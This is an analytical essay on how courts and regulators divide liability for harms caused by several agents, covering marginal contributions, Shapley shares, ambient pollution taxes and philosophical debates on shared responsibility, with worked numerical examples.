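A court overcharges an agent if it makes the agent pay more than its marginal contribution, and it overcharges a group if the group's payments exceed the harm the group caused. Either can happen without the other. When firms A and B pay 975 and 1,375 for a harm of 1,600, neither pays more than its marginal contribution, but together they pay 750 too much. When a court equally splits the loss from two house fires, either of which would have caused the whole loss alone, the total is right, but each fire-setter pays 60 dollars for a marginal contribution of zero. Deterrence sometimes requires one kind of overcharge or the other, so an overcharge is a mistake only if it leads somebody to do something wasteful.

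### Useful activities that stop

Suppose firm A's polluting activity is worth 1,200 to it and adds 975 to the harm, so society gains 225 from it. If a court charges A the full 1,600 because A was one of the causes, A shuts down and the 225 is lost. A smaller overcharge can have the same effect. If the court applies the degree of responsibility dollar by dollar, A pays 1,287.50, which is still more than the activity is worth.

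The remedy is to credit A with the 625 that B would have caused anyway, which brings the charge down to 975. This is the rule that Miceli and Segerson (1991), in *Joint liability in torts*, proposed. When harm is a matter of chance, the credit has to allow for both its probability and its size. Van Velthoven and van Wijck give the formula:

$$\text{A's charge}=H_{AB}-\frac{p_B}{p_{AB}}\,H_B$$

Here H_AB and p_AB are the size and probability of the harm when both agents act, and H_B and p_B are the same figures when only B acts. In Miceli and Segerson's accident, where the probability is 0.20 with both actors and 0.08 with one, the credit is 300 of the 750 and A pays 450. If B alone would have caused a milder accident costing 500, the credit falls to 200 and A pays 550. A then pays 0.20 × 550 = 110 on average, the amount it adds to the expected harm (150 − 40).

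With the credit in place, the two firms still pay 2,350 in total, but this doesn't cause a firm to close when it should stay open. As long as the firms decide separately, A closes only if its activity is worth less than the 975 of harm it adds.

Under negligence, a firm can avoid the charge by taking due care, so even a charge far above its marginal contribution need not force it to close. If A pays 1,600 for emitting 15 units and nothing for emitting 10, it will cut back to 10. This protection fails when courts set the standard of care too high or wrongly find a careful firm negligent.

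### Too much care

Heavy charges can also make agents spend more on preventing a harm than the harm would cost. This can happen when any two of three careless acts cause the 120-dollar loss and care costs each agent 65 dollars. Two careful agents spend 130 dollars in total, but neither will stop taking care, because an agent that stopped would be charged 120 dollars under both marginal contribution and the degree of responsibility.

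The agents may never get into this position. If all three are careless, each pays 60 dollars under the degree of responsibility and nothing under marginal contribution, so none of them spends 65 dollars on care. Which of the two outcomes they reach depends on what each expects the others to do. Shapley shares rule out the wasteful outcome, in which they take care, because an agent that stopped would owe only 60 dollars, less than the cost of care.

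When the agents are identical and any m of n careless acts cause a harm H, a regulator can get the same protection by fixing the charge in advance. It sets the charge at H/(n − m + 1), the degree-based charge when all are careless, regardless of how many actually were. In the example the charge is 60 dollars, so agents take care only if it costs less than 60 dollars, which is exactly when prevention is worthwhile.

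Additive shares do not always prevent excessive care, however. Guttel, Procaccia and Winter's *Shared Liability and Excessive Care* describes two factories beside a lake. Each can install a filter for 6, contamination costs 10, and the waste of either factory is enough to contaminate the lake. Two filters cost 12, so the factories should do without them. If neither has a filter, each pays 5 and neither wants to spend 6. But if one factory installs a filter, the other becomes the only polluter and would owe the full 10, so it installs one too. No rule for dividing the harm can prevent this, because only one defendant is left. The three agents in the 120-dollar case have the same problem if any one act is enough to cause the harm and care costs each of them 50. It is stable for all three to stay careless, as they should, but it is also stable for all three to take care, at a total cost of 150.

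Strict liability with additive shares can even make the wasted spending unavoidable. Suppose the filters cost 4 and 8, and the harm is 10. The first factory installs its filter whatever the other does, because 4 is less than half the harm. The second then installs one too, because 8 is less than the 10 it would pay as the only polluter. Charging marginal contributions would make it possible to avoid this waste. If both factories polluted, each would pay nothing, because the other's pollution would have contaminated the lake anyway, so neither would have a reason to install a filter first.

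The fixed charge doesn't work here because the costs differ. Each factory would be charged 5, so the first would install its filter for 4 and the second would go on polluting. The total cost would be 14, which is worse than having no filters.

Guttel and colleagues find a similar bias when factories can adjust their care by degrees. Suppose each factory contaminates the lake with some probability, independently of the other, and they split the loss if both do. The second factory's probability is one half. If the first lowers its own probability by 10 percentage points, the risk to the lake falls by only 5 points, because half the time the other factory would have contaminated it anyway. But the first factory's expected payment falls by 7.5 per cent of the harm, since it avoids the whole loss in half of those cases and half the loss in the rest. The factory saves more than society does, so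 it takes too much care. Charging a factory only when the other didn't contaminate the lake would make the two savings equal.

Under negligence, the trouble arises because courts usually ask whether the defendant left out a precaution that would have prevented more harm than it cost, taking the other parties' conduct as given. Once one factory has a filter, a filter at the other would cost 6 and prevent a loss of 10, so going without one looks negligent. The waste disappears if the court can identify the best arrangement for both factories together and excuses anyone who follows it. It also disappears if care can be adjusted in arbitrarily small steps, because each factory then has a reason to take slightly less care in response to the other.

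Guttel and colleagues propose an "excessive-care defense". A factory without a filter could show that two filters would cost 12 to prevent a loss of 10. Under negligence it would owe nothing. Under strict liability it would share the loss with the other factory as if both had polluted, so it would owe 5 and wouldn't buy the filter. The defence requires evidence about everybody's costs of care. Courts look at single precautions partly to avoid needing that evidence, but here the defendant has to produce it. Guttel and colleagues also suggest making it easier for potential injurers to coordinate, since each may be overspending only because it fears that the other will. They argue that current contract and tort rules often discourage such coordination.

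### One owner or many accomplices

So far each agent has decided for itself. Suppose instead that one company owns two agents, and both are needed to cause the 120-dollar harm. Each agent's marginal contribution is 120 dollars, so the company pays 240 dollars if the harm occurs. It would therefore spend up to 240 dollars to prevent a harm of 120 dollars.

The remedy is to charge the owner once, by comparing the actual harm with the harm that would have occurred if none of its agents had acted. The company then owes 120, the same as a group acting in concert would owe under the joint liability that van Velthoven and van Wijck recommend. If a single company owned both polluting firms, it would owe 1,600 instead of 2,350. If three agents are needed to cause the harm and the company owns two of them, the company and the outsider owe 120 each.

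Charging the owner once can also increase the total penalty. If either of the company's two agents could have caused the harm alone, each has a marginal contribution of zero, and a court that assessed them separately would charge the company nothing. If the court treated them as one agent, the company would pay 120. An owner therefore has a reason to present its agents as separate or as one, depending on the harm function, so the penalty rules should specify beforehand how to count them. The natural unit to charge is whoever decides how much to spend on precautions.

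People who plan a harm together can lower their charges by bringing in accomplices they don't need. Suppose the harm takes two agents, and compare what different numbers of participants pay in total:

| Participants | Marginal contribution | Degree times harm | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 | 240 | 120 |
| 3 | 0 | 180 | 120 |
| 10 | 0 | 133 | 120 |

Adding one unnecessary accomplice reduces everyone's marginal contribution to zero. Degree-based charges fall more slowly, but if the original pair recruits eight others, the charge per person drops from 120 dollars to about 13. The pair could pay all ten charges and still save about 107 dollars compared with the 240 they would owe without recruits. The Shapley total stays at 120 dollars, though the pair's combined share falls from 120 to 24.

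Treating everyone in the plan as one agent removes the advantage, because the group then owes 120 dollars whatever its size. A court should not do this to ten agents who acted independently, because they would share a bill despite having no way to coordinate. Their lower degree-based charge is also justified, because preventing the harm would take nine careful agents instead of one, which is worthwhile only if care costs each of them less than about 13 dollars.

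### Agents who cannot pay, and agents who fear risk

A charge cannot deter an agent by more than the agent has to lose. If care costs 50 dollars and a careless agent owns only 45, raising its charge from 40 dollars to 120 will not make it take care. Charges that sum to more than the harm reach this limit sooner than additive shares do, and they then look more effective on paper than they are. Suppose firm B owes its marginal contribution of 1,375 but has only 500. With A's 975, the court collects 1,475, which is 125 less than the harm.

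Making A cover the gap brings back the first problem. If A has to pay whatever B can't, it owes 1,100 and will close an activity worth 1,000 that adds only 975 to the harm. According to Guttel and colleagues, nearly 40 American states have changed their rules on multiple injurers, and a central argument for the change was that the old rules deterred useful activities by making solvent defendants pay for others' harm. Capping A's payment at its marginal contribution protects A, but someone else then has to bear the shortfall.

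Lawmakers sometimes extend liability to parties who do business with the polluter, such as its lenders. This provides more money to compensate victims and gives those parties a reason to supervise the polluter. They should pay only what the polluter cannot, since charging them the same amount again would repeat the mistake of charging a common owner twice. Requiring the polluter to buy insurance or post a deposit before any harm occurs has much the same effect.

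When one agent is insolvent, the others may also take more or less care, depending on the liability rule. Guttel and colleagues show that under strict liability, solvent injurers bear more of the loss and so take more care, which worsens the problem of excessive care. Under negligence they can take less, because when precautions work only in combination, one injurer's failure to take any makes the others' precautions less valuable, and the court will require less care from them.

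A charge that is correct on average overcharges a risk-averse owner. A regulator who catches firm A half the time has to charge it 1,950 to make its expected payment 975. Suppose A's owner has 2,500 dollars, including 1,100 that the activity earns, and values money by its square root, so that each further dollar matters less. Running the activity leaves the owner with an equal chance of 550 or 2,500, which the owner values the same as a certain 1,349. Closing it leaves 1,400, so the owner closes an activity worth more than the harm it adds. If the regulator caught A every time and charged 975, the owner would keep 1,525 and carry on. The remedy is better detection with lower charges, up to the point where detection costs more than it saves.

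Rasmusen showed that fear of risk can also be useful, because it lets charges that sum to the harm deter people whom an ordinary division would not. Suppose the 120-dollar harm takes three careless agents, each of whom owns 300 dollars. Under his "scapegoat" contract, if the harm occurs, a lottery picks one agent to lose all 300. The victim receives 120 and the other two agents get 90 each. In the "massacre" version, the lottery picks two agents to lose 300 each, and the third gets the 480 left after the victim's 120.

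| Charge on three careless agents | Average payment per agent | Equivalent certain loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 40 | 40 |
| Scapegoat | 40 | 127 |
| Massacre | 40 | 213 |

The last column again assumes that agents value money by its square root. If care costs 50 dollars, both lotteries deter them but equal division doesn't. Rasmusen's massacre contract works in the most cases because it gives each agent the highest possible chance of the worst outcome.

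In his model, output depends only on the agents' efforts, so the lottery never takes place if everybody complies. But most harms depend partly on chance, so even careful agents would sometimes face the lottery. The fear that makes it effective would then burden them and give them a reason to give up useful activities.

### An enforcer who profits from harm

Someone who collects penalties larger than the harm may want the harm to occur. Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal raised this objection in 1984 against Holmstrom's scheme for teams, in which an outsider keeps the output if the members fall short of their target. The outsider earns more when the team fails, and so has a reason to bribe a member to slack off.

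Under the collective fine on the two firms, the bribe can be very small. Each firm pays 401 if the harm exceeds 400. If both emit 10 units, each makes a profit of 500 and the enforcer collects nothing. If A emits 30 while B still emits 10, A makes 900 before the fine and 499 after it, one dollar less than if it had complied. An enforcer that keeps the fines can therefore pay A two dollars to emit 30 and collect 802 in fines, while the harm rises from 400 to 1,600.

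The fine leaves A almost indifferent because the regulator set it just high enough to deter. A larger fine would raise the bribe, but it would raise the enforcer's takings by twice as much, since both firms pay it. Martin Gaynor replied in 1989 that a suitably designed scheme can remove the enforcer's temptation, and other economists have defended the original objection against him. Rasmusen also recognised the problem, and he sees it as an advantage of his lotteries that no outsider has to receive the money.

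The objection is weaker when the enforcer has to compensate the victims. If it collected 802 and then owed them 1,600, it would lose money on the bribe. The objection is also weaker for a public authority whose officials gain nothing from the fines, though an authority that depends on fines for its budget is still somewhat tempted.

### Errors in the evidence

Even a correct rule can assign an agent too much blame if the court is wrong about what the agent did. Triantafyllou and colleagues define a safeguard called Blackstone consistency, after the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. A method is Blackstone consistent if uncertainty about the agents' behaviour never leads it to give any agent more blame than that agent would receive if the court knew everything.

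Suppose a court knows that A and B together emitted 40 units but not how much each emitted. A may have emitted anything from 12 to 18 units, and the true figure is 15. The harm is 1,600 however the emissions were split, and each firm's Shapley share is 40 for each unit it emitted.

| Method | A pays | B pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True emissions | 600 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| A single estimate that is wrong (A emitted 18) | 720 | 880 | 1,600 |
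| The lowest share that fits the evidence, for each firm separately | 480 | 880 | 1,360 |

In the second row the total is right, but A pays 120 too much. The third row satisfies Blackstone consistency, because neither firm can pay more than its true share. It leaves 240 of the loss uncovered because the court assumes that A emitted 12 units when it charges A, but 18 when it charges B. Blackstone consistency doesn't stop a group from paying too much if the underlying rule allows it. Applied to marginal contributions, it would charge at least 816 to A and 1,276 to B, for a total of 2,092.

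In simulations, Triantafyllou and colleagues compared three ways of computing Shapley shares from uncertain evidence, using estimates of the agents' behaviour drawn at random within a set distance of the truth. The first method, which computed shares from a single estimate, typically assigned an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. The second took the lowest blame for each agent separately. It never overcharged anyone, but it left more of the loss unassigned as the evidence got worse. The third computed every share from the most favourable account of the whole team's behaviour. Its total never exceeds the true loss and is higher than the second method's, but an individual agent can still receive too much blame.

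The safeguard also takes more computing. In the four-agent simulation it needed about 92 seconds, compared with 4 for the third method and 2 for the single estimate. And it works only if the true behaviour is among the possibilities the court considers. If A emitted 11 units, a court that had ruled out anything below 12 would still overcharge A.

When the evidence was uncertain, average participation, which already assigns less than the full loss, stayed closest to its own correct answer. Marginal contributions did worst, falling to zero. A court that uses the safeguard but still wants to deter should also gather better evidence. In the example, narrowing A's range from 12–18 units to 14–16 would reduce the uncovered loss from 240 to 80.

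### Charging every polluter for all the pollution

Sometimes there is no evidence about individual conduct. A monitoring station can measure the fertiliser in a stream but can't show which farm it came from, and the amount also depends on the weather. In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1985, published as a journal article in 1988), Segerson proposed charging every suspected polluter according to the total pollution, which economists call an ambient tax. This tax shows on a large scale both why one would charge every contributor heavily and what can go wrong.

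If x is the measured pollution and x̄ the target, polluter i pays

$$T_i(x)=\begin{cases}t_i(x-\bar x)+k_i & \text{if }x>\bar x\\[2pt] t_i(x-\bar x) & \text{if }x\le\bar x\end{cases}$$

The first term is a tax on pollution above the target, which becomes a subsidy when pollution is below it. The second, k, is a fixed penalty for missing the target by any amount. The regulator can use either term or both. To get the right amount of care from the tax alone, it sets the tax rate t so that each polluter's expected saving from a little more care equals the cost of that care. If the harm from each unit of pollution is constant, every polluter pays the full harm of each extra unit, whoever caused it.

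The two firms show how it works. As before, each earns 60a − a² from emitting a units, and 10 units each is socially efficient. At a total of 20 units, one more unit adds harm at a rate of 40, so the regulator sets the tax at 40 per unit of total emissions. Emitting another unit then costs a firm 40 whatever the other firm does, and each firm chooses 10. The regulator doesn't need to know who emitted what. Whether the firms overpay depends on the other details of the tax:

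| Tax on each firm | Each firm's payment at 10 units each | Emissions if the firms decide separately | Emissions if they agree on a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 for every unit of the total | 800 | One firm emits 10, the other leaves | One firm emits 10, the other leaves |
| 40 for every unit above 20, and 40 back for every unit below | 0 | 10 each | None |
| 40 for every unit above 20, nothing back | 0 | 10 each | 10 each |

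In the first row, the firms would pay 1,600 in total for a harm of 400. Each would earn 500 and pay 800, so one would leave, and profits minus harm would fall from 600 to 400. *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden* (Karp, 1998) mentions this risk of having the wrong number of firms. Segerson notes that farmers can't refuse the tax but can stop farming.

In the second row, each firm also receives a payment of 800, in the form of a target of 20 units. This removes the overcharge without weakening the incentive, because the payment doesn't depend on how much the firm emits. But the subsidies can become very large, since every polluter receives credit for the whole reduction. If total emissions fall from 20 to 19 units, the harm falls by 39 and the regulator pays out 80. Karp points out that polluters may not believe in a lump-sum payment, because if pollution turned out lower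 than planned, they would receive more than the regulator intended, and it might withdraw the payment.

Under the scheme in the second row, the outcome is worse if the polluters can talk to each other. Together they receive 80 for every unit they cut, which is more than any unit earns them. If they agree to stop emitting altogether, each collects 800 instead of earning 500, and the public pays 1,600 to avoid a harm of 400. The firms then pollute too little, which is the opposite of the usual worry about collusion. Dropping the subsidy, as in the third row, removes the temptation. Segerson's combined scheme is a compromise that uses a low tax and subsidy rate and adds a fixed penalty to make up for the weaker incentive to cut emissions.

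All of this assumes that firms work out their best course of action, which real people may not do. Laboratory experiments have tested charges of this kind on groups (Spraggon 2002; Alpízar, Requate and Schram 2004; Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas 2005; Vossler and colleagues 2006), and a regulator should look at the results before relying on the arithmetic.

Karp also gives a reason why firms may pay less under an ambient tax than the simple calculation suggests. Suppose the regulator raises the tax rate while total emissions exceed the target and lowers it while they are below. A firm that cuts its emissions now reduces the rate it will pay later. This matters more to a firm that pays the rate on everybody's emissions, so a lower rate is enough to keep it at the target. Once emissions have settled there, the rates are

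$$s_{\text{ambient}}=s^*-\frac{\alpha X^*}{r},\qquad s_{\text{individual}}=s^*-\frac{\alpha X^*}{rn}$$

where s* is the rate that would be needed if it were fixed, X* is the target, n is the number of firms, r is the interest rate, and α is how fast the tax rate responds to each unit above or below the target. For the two firms, s* is 40 and X* is 20. With an interest rate of 5 per cent and a response of 7.5 cents a year per unit, the ambient rate settles at 10 and each firm pays 200. If the regulator could measure and tax each firm's own emissions, the rate would settle at 25 and each firm would pay 250. With a slower response of 5 cents, the order reverses, and each firm pays 400 under the ambient tax and 300 under the individual one. The result therefore depends on firms that look far ahead and a tax that adjusts quickly.

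An ambient tax also requires a group small enough for each polluter to notice its own effect on the total. Karp says it would fail for car exhaust, because every driver would treat the tax as a fixed cost. Farms that drain into one stretch of water are better candidates, and Florida has used related measures. Under the Everglades Forever Act, a land tax rises if total phosphorus doesn't fall, and a policy for Lake Okeechobee taxes dairies if water-quality goals for the lake aren't met. Even where an ambient tax is feasible, the regulator must estimate each polluter's costs and how its precautions affect the water, which Segerson thought would require models of individual watersheds.

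## Checking for fairness

A charge can deter well and waste nothing but still be unfair. If it takes all three agents to cause the 120-dollar harm, charging each of them 120 dollars gives each the right incentive. But the agents can object that together they owe 360 dollars for a loss that would have cost a lone wrongdoer 120. If the court cuts the charge to 40 dollars each, the victim can complain that every wrongdoer pays two thirds less just because others took part. Philosophers have defended both objections, and no rule can meet both in every case.

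### A discount for company

Suppose any one act is enough to cause the harm, and an agent who acts alone owes 120 dollars. If two others do the same thing at the same moment, that agent's Shapley share falls to 40 dollars, although its act and the loss are unchanged. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman objected to such reductions in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985), denying that anyone's responsibility for an outcome shrinks merely because others are responsible for it too. On this view, if two gunmen shoot a man at once and either bullet would have killed him, each is as responsible for the death as if he had fired alone.

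Zimmerman thought the same of the case where both bullets were needed to kill the victim. A single killer also depends on things outside his control, such as a clear line of fire and a victim without a bulletproof vest, and nobody thinks this makes him less responsible. Zimmerman saw no reason why it should matter that one of these conditions is another person's shot. One reply is that we normally treat a clear line of fire as background and a second shot as a cause, just as we treat oxygen as background to a forest fire and a dropped match as a cause. On this view, a gunman whose bullet was not enough to kill only partly caused the death, and he is less responsible than one whose bullet was enough.

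This reply doesn't assume a fixed amount of blame to be divided among the agents. The gunman's part in the death would be just as small if the other bullet had come from a gun that fell off a shelf and went off. His responsibility is lower because his bullet wasn't enough to kill, whether or not anybody else is to blame.

We can test penalty rules the same way, by replacing the other agents with accidents of nature. Marginal contribution and the degree of responsibility both pass, because they compare what happened with what would have happened, whether or not the other causes were people. The Shapley value fails, because an agent's share depends on whether the other causes are counted as agents. Suppose a harm of 120 dollars has one agent and two natural events as its causes, and the court takes the natural events as given. If all three causes were needed, the agent pays 120 dollars instead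 of 40. If any one was enough, the agent pays nothing instead of 40. The court could keep the agent's share at 40 by listing the natural events as agents, but then the victim would bear the other 80.

Kaiserman (2017) accepts that consequence in *Partial Liability*. Tort law usually makes a defendant liable for the whole loss or for none of it. Kaiserman argues that a defendant should be liable only to the degree that the wrongdoing contributed to the loss. He bases this on corrective justice, the idea that tort law exists to make wrongdoers repair the losses they wrongfully cause. In one of his examples, a drunk driver and a rainstorm together cause a crash. If the probability of a crash is 0.9 given the driver and 0.2 given the storm, dividing each probability by their sum gives a contribution of 0.82 for the driver and 0.18 for the storm. For a loss of 120 dollars, the driver would owe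 about 98 dollars and the victim would bear about 22.

### The trapped miners

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) used examples of good deeds to argue against dividing an outcome among the people who produce it. He criticized the "share-of-the-total view", on which each person who helps produce a result counts as having produced an equal part of it. Parfit tested this view by asking what a person should do if it were true.

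Suppose a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and four people standing on a platform are just heavy enough to raise the lift that will save them. You are one of five people who could help, but you could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If all five of you stand on the platform, your share is 20 lives, which is more than ten, so on this view you should stay. But the other four would have saved the miners without you, so your staying saves no additional lives and the ten other people die.

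Now suppose there are only four possible rescuers, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the miners is twenty-five lives, so the view implies that you should leave. If you leave, you save fifty people, but the hundred miners die.

| | Your share of the total | Difference you make to the miners | Lives you could save elsewhere | What saves most lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five possible rescuers | 20 | 0 | 10 | Leave |
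| Four possible rescuers | 25 | 100 | 50 | Stay |

Parfit's remedy is to count the difference each person's act makes, or their marginal contribution. When four rescuers together save a hundred miners, each counts as having saved a hundred lives, so the total is 400. Parfit saw no objection to this, because each person saves the hundred with the others' help.

The three agents in the 120-dollar case make the same mistake if each compares the cost of care only with its 40-dollar share. Parfit's argument supports the earlier finding that shares can be a poor guide to how to act, but it doesn't show that dividing a bill afterwards is unfair. If the miners' families gave the four rescuers a reward of 100 dollars, each could take 25 dollars without having reasoned badly about whether to help.

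Counting differences also causes problems when acts are redundant. If two people shoot a man and either bullet would have killed him, neither made a difference, so on Parfit's definition neither harmed him. Parfit accepts this but adds that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. He holds responsible the smallest group that would have prevented the harm if every member had acted differently. Without the word "smallest", the group could include Fred Astaire, because the man would also have lived if Astaire and both gunmen had all acted differently.

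The definition can treat people differently even when their acts look much alike. Suppose X tricks someone into drinking a deadly poison, and Y kills the victim just before it takes effect. If Y would have killed the victim anyway, the group is X and Y together. But if Y acts only because the victim is already dying, and kills him as a side effect of saving somebody else, the group is X alone, because Y would have done nothing if X had done nothing.

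When any one of the three agents could have caused the 120-dollar harm, Parfit's group is all three. When any two would have been enough, any pair qualifies, so there is no single smallest group. Parfit noticed this problem in a case where five rescuers stand on a platform that needs four, and said his definition would need a further claim. The degree of responsibility does give an answer in these cases. It equals one divided by the size of the smallest group that includes the agent, so it is 1/3, 1/2 and 1 in the three patterns.

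*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports an objection to Parfit by Eggleston. If an act that changed nothing can be wrong because of what the group did, then merely taking part matters morally, and Eggleston thinks this conflicts with Parfit's reasons for rejecting shares. Jackson instead objects that consequentialists make no mistake when they judge an act by its own effects alone. In setting penalties, Jackson's position would mean penalizing nobody for a redundant act. Anyone who finds that intolerable has already accepted that participation counts for something and needs to decide how much it counts.

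Parfit's warning against ignoring small effects is easier to apply. In his example, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, and the water is shared among a thousand wounded men. Each donor gives each man only a thousandth of a pint, but a whole pint in total. Small harms add up in the same way. If a thousand agents each owe 12 cents of the 120 dollars and the regulator waives every charge below a dollar, it collects none of the money.

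### Measuring what each agent brought about

People who want shares to sum to the harm often say that a penalty should be in proportion to what the wrongdoer brought about. That requires a measure. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, start from Wright's test, which asks only whether an act was a necessary element of some set of acts sufficient for the outcome. But one act may have been necessary in more of these sets than another, and the sets can be counted:

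$$\text{share of }i=\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

Here c_i is the number of sets of actual acts that were enough for the outcome but would not have been without agent i. The shares are the Banzhaf index rescaled to sum to one.

The railway bridge collapses under 6 extra units of load. A left 6 units on it, and B and C left 3 each. A's load was necessary in three sufficient sets: A alone, A with B, and A with C. B's and C's loads were each necessary only in the set of B and C. The shares are therefore 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, or 72, 24 and 24 dollars of a 120-dollar loss.

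Braham and van Hees considered counting only sets with no superfluous members, as legal theorists usually do. They rejected this because of an example in which one member of a five-person committee can pass a proposal alone, while the other four can pass it only if at least three of them agree. If all five vote for it, the powerful member's share is 1/13 and each of the others gets 3/13. Counting all the sets in which somebody was necessary gives the powerful member 11/23 and each of the others 3/23.

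Braham and van Hees's method also stops a company from lowering its bill by presenting several agents as one. Suppose three firms each pour a different toxin into a river, and any one of the toxins would have killed the fish. Each firm's share is 1/3. If the first firm buys the third and pours in both toxins, dividing the blame equally between firms would cut their combined share from 2/3 to 1/2. Braham and van Hees instead assign a share to each act and then add up each owner's shares, so the merged firm still has 2/3.

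When agents release different amounts of the same substance, Braham and van Hees divide the amounts into equal units and treat each unit as an act. Suppose one firm pours in 2 litres, another pours in half a litre, and one litre is enough to kill the fish. The larger firm then has four half-litre units and the smaller firm has one, so the shares are 4/5 and 1/5, and the smaller firm would owe 24 dollars of a 120-dollar loss. Under the Shapley value, with each firm's discharge treated as a single act, the smaller firm would owe nothing, because half a litre can't kill the fish alone and the larger firm's 2 litres kill them without it. The results differ because dividing the discharges into units allows for the possibility that the larger firm poured in only part of its 2 litres. If it had poured in only half a litre, the smaller firm's half litre would have been decisive. The court has to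 decide whether that possibility is relevant.

Philosophers disagree about whether such measures describe anything real. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, defends the ordinary idea that one of two factories can contribute more than the other to polluting a river. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, think that talk of degrees of causation is misguided, and they point out that rival measures give very different results. The bridge bears them out on the second point:

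| Way of measuring A's part in the collapse | A's share | A pays, of 120 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient sets | 1/3 | 40 |
| Units of load | 1/2 | 60 |
| All sufficient sets in which an agent was necessary | 3/5 | 72 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 80 |

The shares in all four methods sum to the harm, so a judge who insists on that property still has to choose among charges that differ by a factor of two. The Shapley axioms offer one way to choose, but Braham and van Hees doubt that one of them, additivity, holds for causation. They say that combining two cases creates a new causal structure, and that there is no general reason why its values should be sums of the old ones. The objection is weaker for money. If pollution destroys two fish farms, the losses add up, whatever one thinks about the causes.

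### Why the total should match the loss

The best argument for additive shares compares a group with a lone wrongdoer. One firm that emits 40 units does 1,600 dollars of harm and owes 1,600 dollars. Two firms that emit 15 and 25 units do the same harm, but together they owe 2,350 dollars if each pays its marginal contribution. The extra 750 dollars can't be a payment for harm done, because nobody suffered that harm.

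A defender of the higher charges can answer that each firm faced its own choice. If the lone firm had cut its emissions from 40 units to 25, it would have saved 975 dollars, which is what firm A pays for its 15 units. Cutting from 40 to 15 would have saved it 1,375 dollars, which is what firm B pays for its 25. Each firm therefore pays what the lone firm would have paid for the same decision. But the lone firm could never save both amounts, because shutting down altogether would save it only 1,600 dollars. The marginal charges are fair to each firm when judged separately, but their total is hard to justify to the two firms together.

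Firms can also complain that a charge depends on what others did, which they couldn't control. When it takes all three agents to cause the harm, a careless agent owes 120 dollars under marginal contribution if the other two are careless, and nothing if either of them takes care. Under additive shares, the same agent would still owe either 40 dollars or nothing, depending on the others. Any charge based on what actually happened depends partly on luck. The degree of blame avoids this because it is based on what the agent believed, and it doesn't sum to the harm.

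Causal shares often don't match what people deserve, which weakens the proportionality argument for additive shares. Braham and van Hees give the example of a junior officer who orders the wrongful execution of a prisoner while a senior officer, who could have overruled him, stays silent. Their measure gives each officer half the causal contribution, but the senior officer is more responsible because of his authority.

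Braham and van Hees also describe a committee whose members have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, with 51 needed to pass a proposal. The first three members vote for something that will foreseeably harm an outsider. The third member's causal share is zero, because no group of supporters needed that member's votes to reach 51. If a fourth member had also voted in favour, the third member's share would have been one tenth, because the 35 votes and two blocks of 15 would have been enough without the second member. The third member did the same thing in both cases, and Braham and van Hees think one could blame that member even in the first. Additive shares can therefore rise from zero, as well as fall, when another person joins in.

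The principle that like contributors should be treated alike doesn't favour either side. Within one case, identical agents receive the same charge under the Shapley value, the degree of responsibility and marginal contribution. Between cases, the charge for the same act can differ. Under additive shares, an agent whose act was enough to cause 120 dollars of harm owes 120 dollars if it acted alone and 40 if two others did the same. Zimmerman's supporters can call this unequal treatment of the same act, while defenders of additive shares can say that each agent answers for its part of a single loss.

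### Paying for a loss and being blamed for an act

One way to settle the dispute is to separate repayment from blame. Repayment is limited to the 120 dollars the victim lost, but blame has no such limit, just as the fines on a hundred speeding drivers need not add up to any particular sum. Braham and van Hees allow for this because they hold that someone with only a partial share of the cause may still bear full responsibility, even though the causal shares always sum to one. A court could then order each of the three agents to repay 40 dollars and fine each one separately for what it did.

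This meets both complaints fairly well when the payments actually serve as repayment and the fines as punishment. A wrongdoer who acted with others repays less than one who acted alone, but still pays the full fine. The group repays no more than a lone wrongdoer would, although it pays more fines because more people did wrong. The approach also shows that Zimmerman's view is compatible with additive damages. Two gunmen who are each fully responsible are equally responsible, so each can pay half the compensation and still be fully to blame.

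Separating the charge for the loss from the fine doesn't justify every charge that deters. Suppose a loss of 120 dollars occurs only if all three agents act, and the regulator wants each to have 120 dollars at stake. It can charge each agent 40 for the loss and add a fine of 80. But that 80 is the gap between the agent's marginal contribution and its Shapley share, and doesn't measure how badly the agent behaved. If any one act had been enough to cause the loss, each agent's marginal contribution would be zero, and the same calculation would give a fine of minus 40.

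A fixed fine for the act avoids that absurdity but can cause waste. Suppose care costs 50 dollars and the fine for carelessness is 20. When all three agents are careless, each faces a total charge of 60, which gives each a reason to take care. The fine is useful if it takes two or three careless acts to cause the harm. If one is enough, the fine leads all three to take care when none of them should, so a fine that reflected blame would have been zero. Whether an act deserves a fine can therefore depend on the harm function, as the act's marginal contribution does.

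Kaiserman's principle raises a further difficulty because it ties each defendant's liability to their own contribution. If the drunk driver repays 98 dollars and the storm accounts for the other 22, even compensation doesn't add up to the loss. People who distinguish repayment from blame can still disagree about whether the victim is entitled to those 22 dollars.

A charge set above an agent's share to deter harm needs its own defence, because it is neither repayment nor punishment. The most convincing defence is that the agent knew about the charge beforehand and could have avoided it at a reasonable cost. An agent that could have prevented the whole 120-dollar loss by spending 50 dollars has little reason to complain if it owes 120. This defence fails if the agent couldn't have known that others were acting, or if the regulator worked out the charge only after the harm.

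### The tests on the three patterns

The fourth rule in the table below applies Kaiserman's principle, assuming that an act contributes in full if it was enough to cause the harm alone, one half if two such acts were needed, and one third if three were needed. When any two of the three acts were enough, each agent belongs to two sufficient pairs, and the rule counts that agent's part in only one of them.

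| Charge on each agent | Shapley share | Degree times harm | Marginal contribution | Contribution towards a sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one suffices | 40 | 40 | 0 | 120 |
| Any two suffice | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| It takes all three | 40 | 120 | 120 | 40 |

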